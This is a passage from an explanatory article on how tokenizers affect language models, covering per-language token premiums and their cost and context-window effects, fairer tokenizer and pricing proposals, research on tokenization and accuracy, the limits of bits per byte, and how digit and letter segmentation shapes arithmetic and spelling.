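The extra cost is tiny for a short question. Roy and colleagues estimate that sending 1,000 of their texts to GPT-4o costs seven cents more in Bengali than in English, and 18 cents more in Yoruba. The difference matters more to a company that processes millions of documents. Solatorio, Stefanini Vicente and colleagues (2024), of the World Bank, found that OpenAI's models cost more for speakers of languages used in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

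A higher token premium also means that less content fits in the context window. Roy and colleagues estimate how much English-equivalent content fits by dividing the window size by the premium. By this estimate, a 128,000-token window holds about 82,000 tokens' worth in Bengali (128,000/1.56) and about 54,000 in Yoruba. An Indian investor quoted by IT之家 gives the example of an AI tutor, which has to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes and its own explanations. In a language with a high premium, this history fills the window sooner, which makes the teaching worse.

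Answers also take longer to generate. At the same speed per token, an answer with 1.5 times as many tokens takes 1.5 times as long. The time needed to read a long prompt is harder to predict. One part of the computation compares every token with the others, and in the standard design this part grows with the square of the prompt's length. With a premium of 1.58, it requires 1.58², or about 2.5, times as much computation. Serval doesn't estimate the total delay, because computation in other parts of the model grows more slowly and many newer designs limit these comparisons.

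Running an open-weight model on the user's own machine avoids the bill, but the extra tokens still take up memory and time. Roy and colleagues warn that switching to open models can make the problem worse, since Bengali had a premium of about 4.5 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. But this depends on the model. Gemma 3 is also open, and its Hindi premium is the lowest in Serval's table.

### Long agent sessions

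An agent works in many turns, and at each turn the program commonly sends the model the whole history again. If every turn adds *a* English tokens' worth of text, the total input after *n* turns is

$$C(n)=P\,a\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

The ratio between two languages stays at *P*, but the absolute gap grows with the square of the number of turns. In Serval's example, each turn is 5,000 tokens in English and French has a premium of 1.41. The French user has paid for about 113,000 more tokens than the English user after 10 turns, and about 1.7 million more after 40.

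Price tiers can also increase the ratio. In September 2026, Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the prompt had up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 when it was longer. The French session passes this limit at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn costs about 2.8 times as much as the English one (2 × 1.41). By turn 40, the French session has cost about $17.40 and the English one $8.20, a difference of 112 percent. The difference then shrinks to 51 percent at turn 80 because both users pay the higher rate.

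With a 128,000-token window, the French session would run out of room at turn 19 and the English one at turn 26. The simulation leaves out prompt caching, in which the provider stores the repeated part of a prompt and charges less for it. Caching would reduce both bills and the dollar gap between them, but it wouldn't enlarge the window.

### Building a fairer tokenizer

The simplest remedy is to give the neglected languages a larger share of the tokenizer's training corpus. Serval's experiment suggests that the first additions help most. But additions also take vocabulary entries from other languages. Serval's prototype for French and English had the same vocabulary size as Tekken. On text not used in its design, it needed 11.5 percent fewer tokens than Tekken for French and 3.7 percent fewer for English. In an earlier test on news, however, it needed 30 percent more for Spanish, 38 percent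 more for German and about twice as many for Chinese.

Developers first need more text in many languages. In *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, Pollard (2026) reports that 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, have joined an effort to collect it. Such data can lower premiums only if developers use it to build their next tokenizers.

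Parity-aware BPE, a method from 2025, changes how the algorithm picks merges. It works as follows:

1. Measure how well the current vocabulary compresses each language.
2. Find the language with the worst compression.
3. Count pairs in that language's text only, and merge the most frequent one.
4. Apply the new merge to all languages, and repeat.

Suppose the most frequent pair occurs 5,000 times in the English text and 400 times in the Amharic text. Ordinary BPE merges the English pair and saves 5,000 tokens. If Amharic has the worst compression at that point, the parity-aware version merges the Amharic pair instead and saves 400. The English text and the corpus as a whole then take slightly more tokens than they would with ordinary BPE.

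SuperBPE, the variant that allows merges across spaces later in training, reduces the disadvantage of languages that use many spaces. Arnett and colleagues trained SuperBPE tokenizers for single languages, with vocabularies above 64,000 entries. At every vocabulary size they tested, SuperBPE produced fewer tokens on average than ordinary BPE, and token counts varied less between languages. The proportion of spaces still predicted token counts at all but one size, so SuperBPE does not fully remove the disadvantage.

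They also warn that long, rare entries may need more training text than they used, so more tokens could end up under-trained. A shared vocabulary may also behave differently from 97 separate ones. If English dominates the corpus, the most frequent phrases will be English too, and the new entries could widen the gap between languages that they were meant to close.

A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens a text needs in every language, but Arnett and colleagues found no significant difference in how much token counts varied across languages between their smallest vocabularies (8,192 entries) and their largest (262,144). The counts varied significantly less when they chose a different vocabulary size for each language. To do this, they fitted a curve showing how each language's token count falls as its vocabulary grows, used it to predict the size that would reach a common target count,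 and trained a new tokenizer of that size.

Petrov and colleagues suggested building a multilingual vocabulary by combining single-language tokenizers with similar compression. Arnett and colleagues' results indicate that this could work only if some languages get many more entries than others. Those extra entries must either be taken from other languages or add rows to the model's embedding tables. Adding entries to a finished tokenizer may also help less than hoped. When Serval extended Qwen3's vocabulary with 24,269 French tokens, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

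None of these methods makes translations equally long or changes how many bytes a character takes. Arnett and colleagues still found significant effects of translation length and bytes per character after the changes to spaces and vocabulary sizes.

### Changing the price instead

A provider could equalise prices without changing the tokenizer by dividing the price per token in each language by that language's premium. If English costs $2 per million tokens and French has a premium of 1.41, French would cost $1.42 per million, and the same document would cost the same in both languages. The provider would still process the extra tokens, so it would have to accept a lower margin or charge English users more.

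It would also have to decide which premium applies, and a single figure per language is only approximate. In Roy and colleagues' longer programming texts, Bengali had a premium of 1.50 overall but 1.79 in the texts written mostly in Bengali script, because the other texts kept more English terms. Charging by the character would avoid this calculation, but Petrov and colleagues found that it doesn't remove the disparity, and French users would still pay more because their texts are longer. Câmara proposes charging for a licence, for installed capacity or for a completed task. Charging by the task makes the token count irrelevant to the customer, provided both sides can agree on when the task is done.

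The investor in IT之家's report demands less, asking the major laboratories to publish what tasks of equal difficulty cost in each language and to commit to measurable improvements for the worst-served languages. Publishing these costs would also reveal differences that can't be seen from premiums, such as Claude's higher token counts in every language.

A fair price would remove the harm to users' budgets, but a Bengali speaker would still have the same 82,000 tokens' worth of room in the context window and the same wait for an answer. It would not help people who run a model on their own computers or a team that wants to train one. Roy and colleagues estimate that a training text of 100,000 tokens in English becomes 237,000 tokens in Yoruba. Speakers of some languages may also get worse answers, which a lower price would not fix. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues found that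 ten models were less accurate in African languages whose words took more tokens, although such languages also tend to have less training text.

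## How much of a quality difference the tokenizer causes

Lundin and colleagues measured the link between token counts and accuracy in African languages using AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions in 16 languages, covering five subjects from elementary mathematics to international law. For each of ten models, they calculated the average number of tokens per word in each language, called fertility. They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against fertility for every model and subject, 50 lines in all.

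All 50 lines slope downward. By the usual test, 24 of the slopes are statistically significant, and 12 remain so after a correction for running many tests. In those 12, each additional token per word goes with a loss of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. The steepest line is for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.953 - 0.185 \times \text{tokens per word}.$$

One line predicts 58 percent for a language with two tokens per word and 40 percent for one with three. For DeepSeek R1 on general facts, the line is almost flat. All 50 lines are based on the same 16 languages, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

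The slopes don't show that splitting words makes answers worse. When a language has little training text, it gets few vocabulary entries, so its words are split more, and the model also has less text to learn the language from. Either the splitting or the lack of text could produce the downward slope, and Lundin and colleagues state that they don't separate the two.

Training text can be extremely scarce for some languages. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo and colleagues wanted to train a 350-million-parameter model for each of several languages. They gave up on Amharic because FineWeb-2, a large public collection of web text, held less than 5 percent of what they needed. For Urdu it held about 24 percent.

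DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, two of the models in the AfriMMLU results, have nearly the same tokenizer. Both were built from the same base model, but R1 had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. V3 averaged 54.0 percent in the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1 percent. The gap to English shrank from 34.4 to 22.9 points, so the extra training closed a third of it with almost no change in tokenization.

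### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

A cleaner test is to train the same model several times and change only the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues did this in TokSuite, a collection of 14 models that use existing tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries (a byte tokenizer) to about 256,000. The models share an architecture, with about one billion parameters outside the vocabulary tables, and were each trained for 100,000 steps on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Strings that appear in more than one vocabulary started with the same random vector in each model that has them.

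Lopardo and colleagues ran these models on a wide range of benchmarks. Within a language, the best and worst tokenizers scored 3.4 to 8.0 points apart. When scores were averaged over all five languages, the gap was 4.5 points. Scores on single benchmarks varied much more, ranging from 36 to 82 percent on a test of analogies.

These gaps have more than one cause, because the tokenizer also affects a model's size and how much text it trains on. Larger vocabulary tables raised the total size from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, but vocabulary size doesn't explain the ranking. The tokenizers of XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma all have around 250,000 entries, and the models trained with them are spread across the ranking. The models all trained on the same number of tokens, but that came to 100 gigabytes of text with the byte tokenizer and 477 with XGLM's.

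Lopardo and colleagues tested tokens per word and 26 other published measures on 159 models in nine languages, and none reliably predicted the models' scores. Tokens per word should predict scores if splitting words lowers them. Some of the models were new and each covered a single language, such as Amharic, Thai or Urdu. For these, the researchers scaled the amount of training text by the language's byte premium, so that each model had roughly the same amount of content to learn from.

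The Farsi results in TokSuite support the same conclusion. Phi-3's tokenizer uses 4.08 times as many tokens for Farsi as for English, and GPT-4o's uses 1.55 times as many. On 40 easy questions in Farsi, the model with Phi-3's tokenizer got 82 percent right and the model with GPT-4o's got 75 percent. The difference is only three questions, but there is no sign that splitting Farsi into more tokens lowered accuracy.

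A badly fitting vocabulary can still hurt a model's performance. Altıntaş and colleagues cite Ali and colleagues (2024), who found that tokenizers built mainly for English severely lowered results in five European languages. They also cite Rust and colleagues (2021), who found that a tokenizer made for one language mattered about as much as the amount of training text. The number of tokens per word appears to be a poor measure of how well a vocabulary fits.

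### Typos, keyboards and missing accents

Benchmarks mostly use clean text, but people make typos, leave out accents and type on foreign keyboards. Altıntaş and colleagues wrote 40 simple questions, such as "The capital of France is", and native speakers translated them and then altered them in realistic ways. With extra questions on arithmetic and science, the test has about 5,000 items. The researchers report how much of its clean accuracy each model loses:

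$$\text{drop}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{altered accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A model that falls from 90 to 72 percent has a drop of 0.20. The table shows the average over the 14 tokenizers and the two extremes.

| Alteration | Average drop | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styled letters, such as circled ones (English) | 0.53 | XGLM 0.11 | Comma, mBERT 0.61 |
| Optional accents and tone marks (Farsi, Chinese) | 0.44 | TokenMonster 0.33 | Llama 3.2 0.55 |
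| Foreign keyboard or Latin letters (not English) | 0.31 | TokenMonster 0.23 | Qwen3 0.36 |
| Scientific diagrams and notation (English) | 0.28 | TokenMonster 0.10 | Tekken 0.43 |
| Typos and other noise (not English) | 0.21 | BLOOM, ByT5, TokenMonster 0.18 | Aya, Gemma 2 0.25 |
| Typos and other noise (English) | 0.15 | TokenMonster 0.10 | Aya 0.19 |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes (English) | 0.11 | ByT5 0.04 | Tekken 0.18 |

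XGLM does well on styled letters because its tokenizer normalises them to plain ones.

A small typing error can change the tokens completely. In Turkish, "gün sayısı" means "number of days", and Llama 3.2's tokenizer gives each word one token. If the writer puts the space one letter too late ("güns ayısı"), the tokenizer produces four tokens, gü|ns|ay|ısı. But not every failure comes from how the tokenizer splits the text. When "week" is changed to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of the 14 models get the answer wrong, although both words are in the vocabulary.

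Across all alterations, TokenMonster had the smallest drop, 0.17, while the other 13 tokenizers ranged from 0.22 to 0.27. TokenMonster has 32,000 entries and was built only from English. It looks ahead before deciding where to split the text, and it has one entry for "hello" with or without a space in front, where many tokenizers have two. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes it robust, but they didn't test that explanation.

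TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions, 76 percent, compared with 88 percent for Qwen3's. With each model's average drop applied, accuracy on altered questions would be roughly 63 percent for TokenMonster's model and 65 percent for Qwen3's, so TokenMonster's smaller drop does not make its model more accurate on them.

The differences among the other 13 are hard to tell from chance. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 model three times from different random starts, and its average drop was 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. This spread is more than half the range across the 13 tokenizers. They also retrained four models on the same text instead of the same number of tokens. In the main experiment, the Comma tokenizer had a drop of 0.22 and the other three had 0.26. With equal text, all four were between 0.23 and 0.25, and Comma was no longer the best. TokenMonster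 and the byte tokenizer were not among the four.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokenizer alone produces variations comparable to those between released models with vastly different training. This claim is limited to altered text. On clean questions, the released models differed far more from each other than TokSuite's did. The drops on altered text do span about equally wide ranges, from 0.17 to 0.27 in TokSuite and from 0.11 to 0.21 for the released models, excluding one that got only half the clean questions right. But half of TokSuite's range is due to TokenMonster. Training also has a large effect when the tokenizer stays the same. Qwen3-1.7B, a released model about the same size as TokSuite's, had a drop of 0.17, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer had a drop of 0.26.

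### Dialects and rare pronouns

TokSuite also includes questions in regional dialects. The average drop was 0.30 for Farsi dialects, 0.15 for Turkish and 0.12 for Italian. For Farsi, the drop ranged from 0.22 with TokenMonster to 0.37 with Tekken, so speakers of these dialects got clearly worse answers whichever tokenizer the model used. The main cause is more likely to be a lack of dialect text in the training data than the tokenizer.

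There may be no single best tokenizer for varied spelling. In *Tokenization Is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) found that the best tokenizer depended on the kind of task. They compared tasks where spelling should make no difference, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, with tasks where spelling is part of the evidence, such as judging whether two texts have the same author. Schaeffer and Koyejo add, in their review of this work, that a higher token count correlated with better scores on one kind of task and worse scores on the other.

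With rare pronouns, as with rare languages, it is hard to separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of scarce training data. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle et al., 2024) studied English neopronouns such as "xe", which some people use instead of "he" or "she". BPE keeps "he" and "she" whole but splits many neopronouns because they are rare in its corpus, and they are just as rare in the model's training text. When the researchers gave the neopronouns their own tokens and trained the models further, accuracy rose from about 14 to 58 percent. The further training also showed the models more examples, so the gain can't all be credited to the new tokens.

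### Bits per byte

Comparing tokenizers requires a score that doesn't itself favour one of them. Developers usually follow a model's progress by its loss. Measured in bits, a token to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p*. The average per token is no use for comparing tokenizers, because longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Researchers therefore divide by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. If a tokenizer cuts *B* bytes into *N* tokens and the total loss is *L* bits, the result is

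$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{B}=\underbrace{\frac{N}{B}}_{\text{tokens per byte}}\times\underbrace{\frac{L}{N}}_{\text{bits per token}}.$$

Many papers call this measure independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested that belief on models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives all *V* vocabulary entries about the same probability, 1/*V*, so every token costs log₂ *V* bits. A neutral measure would give all such models the same score. On English web text, with BPE vocabularies of three sizes, it doesn't:

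| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.56 | 4.50 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.00 | 5.09 | 3.93 |

The middle model does best even though it is untrained, because its BPE vocabulary already reflects which strings are common in text. If " the" has its own entry, the untrained model with 24,114 entries gives it a probability of 1 in 24,114. The model that works in single bytes has to predict four bytes in a row, so it gives " the" a probability of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

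The measure is also unsuitable for comparing quality between languages. The lowest score an untrained model reached was 3.24 for English, 2.58 for Hindi and 1.83 for Russian, although untrained models have learned none of these languages. Russian and Hindi letters take more bytes than English ones, so the bits are divided by a larger number and the score is lower.

### Why a better score need not mean better answers

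Schaeffer and Koyejo then looked at the trained models released with *TokEval* (2026), software that measures properties of a tokenizer on a chosen text. TokEval also runs 16 basic checks, including how a tokenizer handles digits and accents and whether decoding returns the original text. The models share one 24-layer design and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but with 85 different tokenizers.

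If bits per byte measured quality, it would have a strong negative correlation with test scores. The table gives this correlation on each benchmark's own text. It also compares the spread of scores across tokenizers with the spread across repeated runs using the same tokenizer. The last column is calculated from the ratio of these two spreads, assuming the noise is independent of the tokenizer.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Spread relative to noise | Share of variance due to noise |
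|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | +0.02 | 2.4 | 17% |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.22 | 1.2 | 69% |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.28 | 1.6 | 39% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.30 | 1.4 | 51% |

Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise is part of the reason, but every correlation is less than half the maximum possible with that much noise. On MBPP, more than two thirds of the apparent difference between tokenizers could be due to chance, so other studies that train only one model per tokenizer provide little evidence about which tokenizer is better.

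The remaining reason is that bits per byte depends on things that don't affect a test score. On a multiple-choice question, the loss on the right answer has two parts. The first depends on how likely the model is to give any of the listed options, and the second on how likely it is to pick the right one among them. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the three others 0.01 each. The options have a combined probability of 0.05, so the first part is 4.32 bits and the second is 1.32. Another model gives the right option 0.2 and the others 0.1 each, so the first part is 1 bit and the second is still 1.32. The second model has a much lower total loss, but both choose the same answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the two parts in 49 trained models on four benchmarks, with two ways of posing the questions. In every case, most of the difference between tokenizers was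 in the first part, which has no effect on accuracy.

Tomasz Limisiewicz objected that bits per byte should be measured on a held-out sample of the training text, where it is a good early predictor of a model's performance. The data partly support this. On such a sample, bits per byte had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores. On multilingual text, however, models with worse bits per byte did better on BLiMP and MBPP. Schaeffer and Koyejo replied that a correlation between bits per byte on one kind of text and scores on a test of another kind doesn't show that bits per byte measures the skill being tested. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict GSM8K scores, but the developer would need to know in advance which text to use.

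### Why no measure is neutral

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that a better formula can't fully solve the problem. They list three properties that one would want:

1. For a given tokenizer, only a model that matches the true probabilities of texts gets the best expected score.
2. Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers cut it.
3. Untrained models tie.

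No measure can have all three properties if the untrained models of two tokenizers, A and B, give different probabilities to texts. Suppose texts are drawn at random from the probabilities of A's untrained model, so that this model is exactly right for them. Suppose also that a second model on tokenizer A has the same probabilities as B's untrained model. By the first property, A's untrained model scores better than this second model. By the second property, the second model scores the same as B's untrained model. A's untrained model therefore scores better than B's, which contradicts the third property.

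Bits per byte lacks the third property. A rival measure, which compares each model with the token frequencies of its own tokenizer, lacks the second. The choice between them can change which vocabulary size looks best. In one published set of training runs, vocabularies of 10,240 to 48,128 entries scored best on the rival measure, depending on the size of the model. On bits per character, which is equivalent to bits per byte on a fixed text, the largest vocabulary tried, with 96,256 entries, always scored best.

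### Fairness in the quality of answers

On AfriMMLU, accuracy averaged 30 points lower in the African languages than in English. In TokSuite, changing the tokenizer moved average scores within a language by 3.4 to 8.0 points. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tests differ. The small TokSuite models also scored close to chance on the harder tests, which hides differences between tokenizers, and all five TokSuite languages have plenty of text. Still, changing the tokenizer alone would probably leave most of the gap between English and the African languages in place.

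The tokenizer may matter more for these languages than for English. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite Lotz and colleagues (2025), who found that the choice of tokenizer made little difference on English tasks but a consistent one on multilingual tasks. A developer who tests tokenizers only in English could miss the harm. Bits per byte can't be compared between languages, so to find the harm the developer would have to ask the model the same questions in each language, and also repeat the training runs.

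A tokenizer can also worsen the shortage of data, because developers usually set training budgets in tokens. By Altıntaş and colleagues' counts, Farsi takes 1.93 tokens per word with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.91 with GPT-2's. A budget of 15 billion Farsi tokens therefore holds about 7.8 billion words with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 3.1 billion with GPT-2's. Where more text exists, a developer can avoid this loss by setting each language's budget in words or content instead of tokens, though this takes more computation. Amharic has too little text for this to help.

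## How the cutting of numbers and words affects arithmetic and spelling

Errors in arithmetic and spelling are easier to trace to the tokenizer than errors on general questions, because the tokenizer determines which digits or letters share a token.

### One sum, cut three ways

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) use the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, in which two seven-digit numbers give an eight-digit answer. A tokenizer can cut these numbers into groups of three digits from the left, into groups of three from the right, or into single digits. In the table, a space marks each cut.

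| Method | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Threes from the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |
| Single digits | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 |

When numbers are split into groups of three digits from the right, their place values line up. The last token always holds the hundreds, tens and ones. In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, 080 and 456 give 536, 302 and 529 give 831, and 8 and 3 give 11, with no carry between tokens. If the second number ended in 956 instead, the last tokens would add up to 1,036, and the carry would turn 831 into 832.

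When the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the input tokens line up with each other but not with the tokens of the answer. The last pair of tokens adds up to 6. The middle pair adds up to 1,153, which carries 1 to the first pair, giving 830 + 352 + 1 = 1,183. Grouped by these sums, the answer would be 1183|153|6, but the tokenizer splits it as 118|315|36. The last digit of 1,183, which the carry changes from 2 to 3, therefore comes from the first pair of input tokens but belongs in the second token of the answer.

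Single-digit tokens can't become misaligned in this way, but all three carries in the sum now cross a token boundary. Under every method, the model also writes the answer from left to right while carries move from right to left, so it has to account for carries from digits it hasn't written yet.

### The fourth digit

Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit groups starting from the left. They could send these models only text, so they forced grouping from the right by adding commas, which the tokenizer encodes separately. They used 90 addition problems with inputs of seven to nine digits and put eight worked examples before each. Adding the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

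Other separators in the same places, such as # or $, worked about as well as commas, so the familiarity of commas in numbers probably doesn't explain why they help. The extra tokens they give the model to compute with probably don't explain it either, since separators that grouped digits in threes from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

In a larger set of 1,300 sums, grouping from the left did nearly as well as grouping from the right when the answer was the same length as one of the inputs. When the answer was longer than both, as in the example above, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent right with grouping from the left. Apart from a few answers of the wrong length, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Misalignment is a good explanation, because the fourth digit is the one that ends up in the wrong token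 in the worked example. The number of carries made no clear difference.

When the numbers contained commas, GPT-3.5 made 25 errors in the 1,300 sums. In 24 of them, a digit was off by one, and it was always the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token is added to that digit, but the model has to write the digit before it writes the token that the carry comes from.

GPT-3.5 could also correct the grouping. When the worked examples showed it how to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the question already had commas. The performance gap between the two groupings shrank in a later version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. All these models are now several generations old.

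### How many digits to put in a token

Developers of open models still differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while gpt-oss and newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists Gemma, Mistral and Phi models that also use single digits.

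Longer number tokens make sequences shorter. When Serval changed the French prototype to group digits in threes, the prototype's sequences on one French test set went from 8.7 percent shorter than Mistral's to 10.4 percent shorter. Serval warns that this grouping may harm arithmetic.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested why tokenization might affect arithmetic. They trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that carries ran in the direction of writing. Each number was either one token or three. Unlike in an ordinary model, numbers in the question and the answer could be split differently. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints (saved copies of the model) in each condition.

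| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0% |
| Whole | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole | 98.9% |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's format causes the difference. Models that wrote single digits learned the task quickly from every random start, while models that wrote whole numbers often failed to learn it. But the best models in the table that read digits and wrote whole numbers were almost perfect, so the answer's format seems to determine how hard the task is to learn more than how well a model can do it after learning it.

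The reason is how training corrects errors. If the right answer is 578, a model that writes each number as one token picks from 1,000 tokens, and training treats 579 as just as wrong as 123. A model that writes one digit at a time picks from ten tokens three times, and training corrects each pick separately. The two kinds of model also compute differently. Just before the answer, probes could read only the first digit in the digit-by-digit models, but all three digits in the single-token models.

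Longer tokens can prevent a model from learning basic properties of numbers. In an experiment on six-digit addition, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared three-digit tokens with a vocabulary that had a single token for most six-digit numbers. The embeddings of the three-digit tokens encoded a number's last digit and whether it was even, but those of the six-digit tokens encoded neither, perhaps because there were so many tokens that each occurred too rarely.

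Some researchers want to replace plain digit tokens. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) proposes grouping digits in threes and marking each group's magnitude. It also describes xVal, which represents a number's value as a continuous quantity and so loses the exact digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) presents BitTokens, which encode each number as a single token meant for exact calculation. The paper tests them only on small models, and a commercial model would need a reliable way to recognise numbers in ordinary text and to choose the precision of its answers.

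These differences also affect published comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models' tokenizers cut numbers. Another 83 did not mention it even though they compared models whose tokenizers cut numbers differently, so some of the differences they attribute to reasoning may come from the tokenizer.

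### How a model learns letters it never receives

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str|aw|berry. The model receives three numbers, which don't show that the first token contains one r and the last contains two. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, point out that capitals, spaces and punctuation change where a word is split. The variants of "strawberry" they list use 22 different tokens, so a model has to learn the same spelling many times.

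Models nevertheless learn a lot about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the embeddings of two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) reported that sufficiently large models spell almost perfectly.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, investigated how models learn which letters their tokens contain. They trained small models and used a probe to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The probe scored 66.7 percent on their GPT-style model and 84.0 percent on the much larger GPT-J, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then removed possible clues from the training text or changed the tokenizer.

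One clue to a token's letters is the way the tokenizer cuts words. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the training text with a random one, the probe still scored 58.2 percent with BPE, but 50.0 percent when every word was a single token. BPE's cuts depend on the letters. It splits "abcd" into a|bcd if it merges b and c first, and into ab|cd if it merges c and d first. A token's neighbors therefore carry some information about its letters.

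English spelling gives a stronger clue, because some letters rarely follow others. The researchers cut every word into pieces of up to three letters, so "enterprise" became ent|erp|ris|e. The probe scored 80.3 percent on pieces from inside words but only 50.1 percent on pieces that begin a word, which have no earlier letters to narrow the possibilities. Meaning and grammar also help a little. Words such as "slip" and "slide" share letters and have related meanings, and endings such as -ed and -ly have regular functions. Stripping such endings from the training text lowered a whole-word model's score from 61.2 to 57.3 percent.

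Such clues give models weaker knowledge of long tokens. For the ordinary BPE model, the probe scored 80.4 percent on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 percent on those of seven or more.

### Spelling a word and changing it

A model that can spell a word may still be unable to work with its letters. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on common words. The models were very good at writing out a word letter by letter, but much worse at deciding whether it contained a particular letter. They also struggled to edit words, for example by adding b after every e in "there" to make "thebreb". Command-R+ understood the instruction to insert, since it could insert whole words into a sentence, but it scored 72.8 points lower when inserting letters into a word.

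Counting errors have other causes besides the tokenizer. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on words of four to ten letters. Average accuracy was 77.3 percent for counting a letter and 32.4 percent for finding its last position. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05). It correlated more strongly with word length (−0.21) and the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). For finding a letter's first position, the length of the token containing it mattered more (−0.23), which suggests that long tokens mainly make letters harder to locate.

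*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the models counted the characters in a word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 97.7 percent for single-token words to 46.2 percent for words of six or more tokens. Gemma4-31B counted 11 letters in the 10-letter word "undeclared", which it received as unde|cl|ared. But words with more tokens are usually longer too, so this comparison can't separate the effect of token count from the effect of word length.

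The comparison with random strings is better evidence. The strings were as long as the English words, but the tokenizers cut them into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. Of 197 comparisons across all tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If familiarity explained the differences, the English words would have been easier. The other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference, so the effect is limited.

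Smaller tokens give a model more direct access to individual letters, which probably explains why character-by-character segmentation helped on some letter tasks in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Steger and colleagues found that a small model also learned letter tasks much better after pretraining on random segmentations. Rabe and colleagues added information about a token's bytes to its embedding. In a model with about 900 million parameters, this raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent on counting letters and from 10.3 to 16.2 percent on naming the letter at a given position. With or without this information, the model could not reverse a single word and usually wrote it forwards.

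### From the word to the answer

Two studies examined what happens between a model's encoding of a word's letters and its answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to say immediately how often a letter occurred in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing, but probes could read the right count from the early and middle layers. The researchers then swapped internal activity between prompts and found components in the last layers that made the right answer less likely.

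Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) caution in *Character Information in Language Models* that a probe can often guess how many times a letter appears in a word from the word's length or repeated letters, without any information about that letter. They therefore compared each probe with predictors that had only such clues, in tests on 16 models.

The word's own tokens still revealed its first, last and most frequent letters in every model, and about 70 percent of this signal was already in the embeddings. Asking a question about the letters added a second signal in the later layers, at the position where the model gives its answer. The second signal was stronger in larger models, but the first did not reliably grow with model size. Larger models therefore seem better at bringing letter information to the answer position, though the study doesn't establish how they do so.

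### What scale, reasoning and tools have fixed

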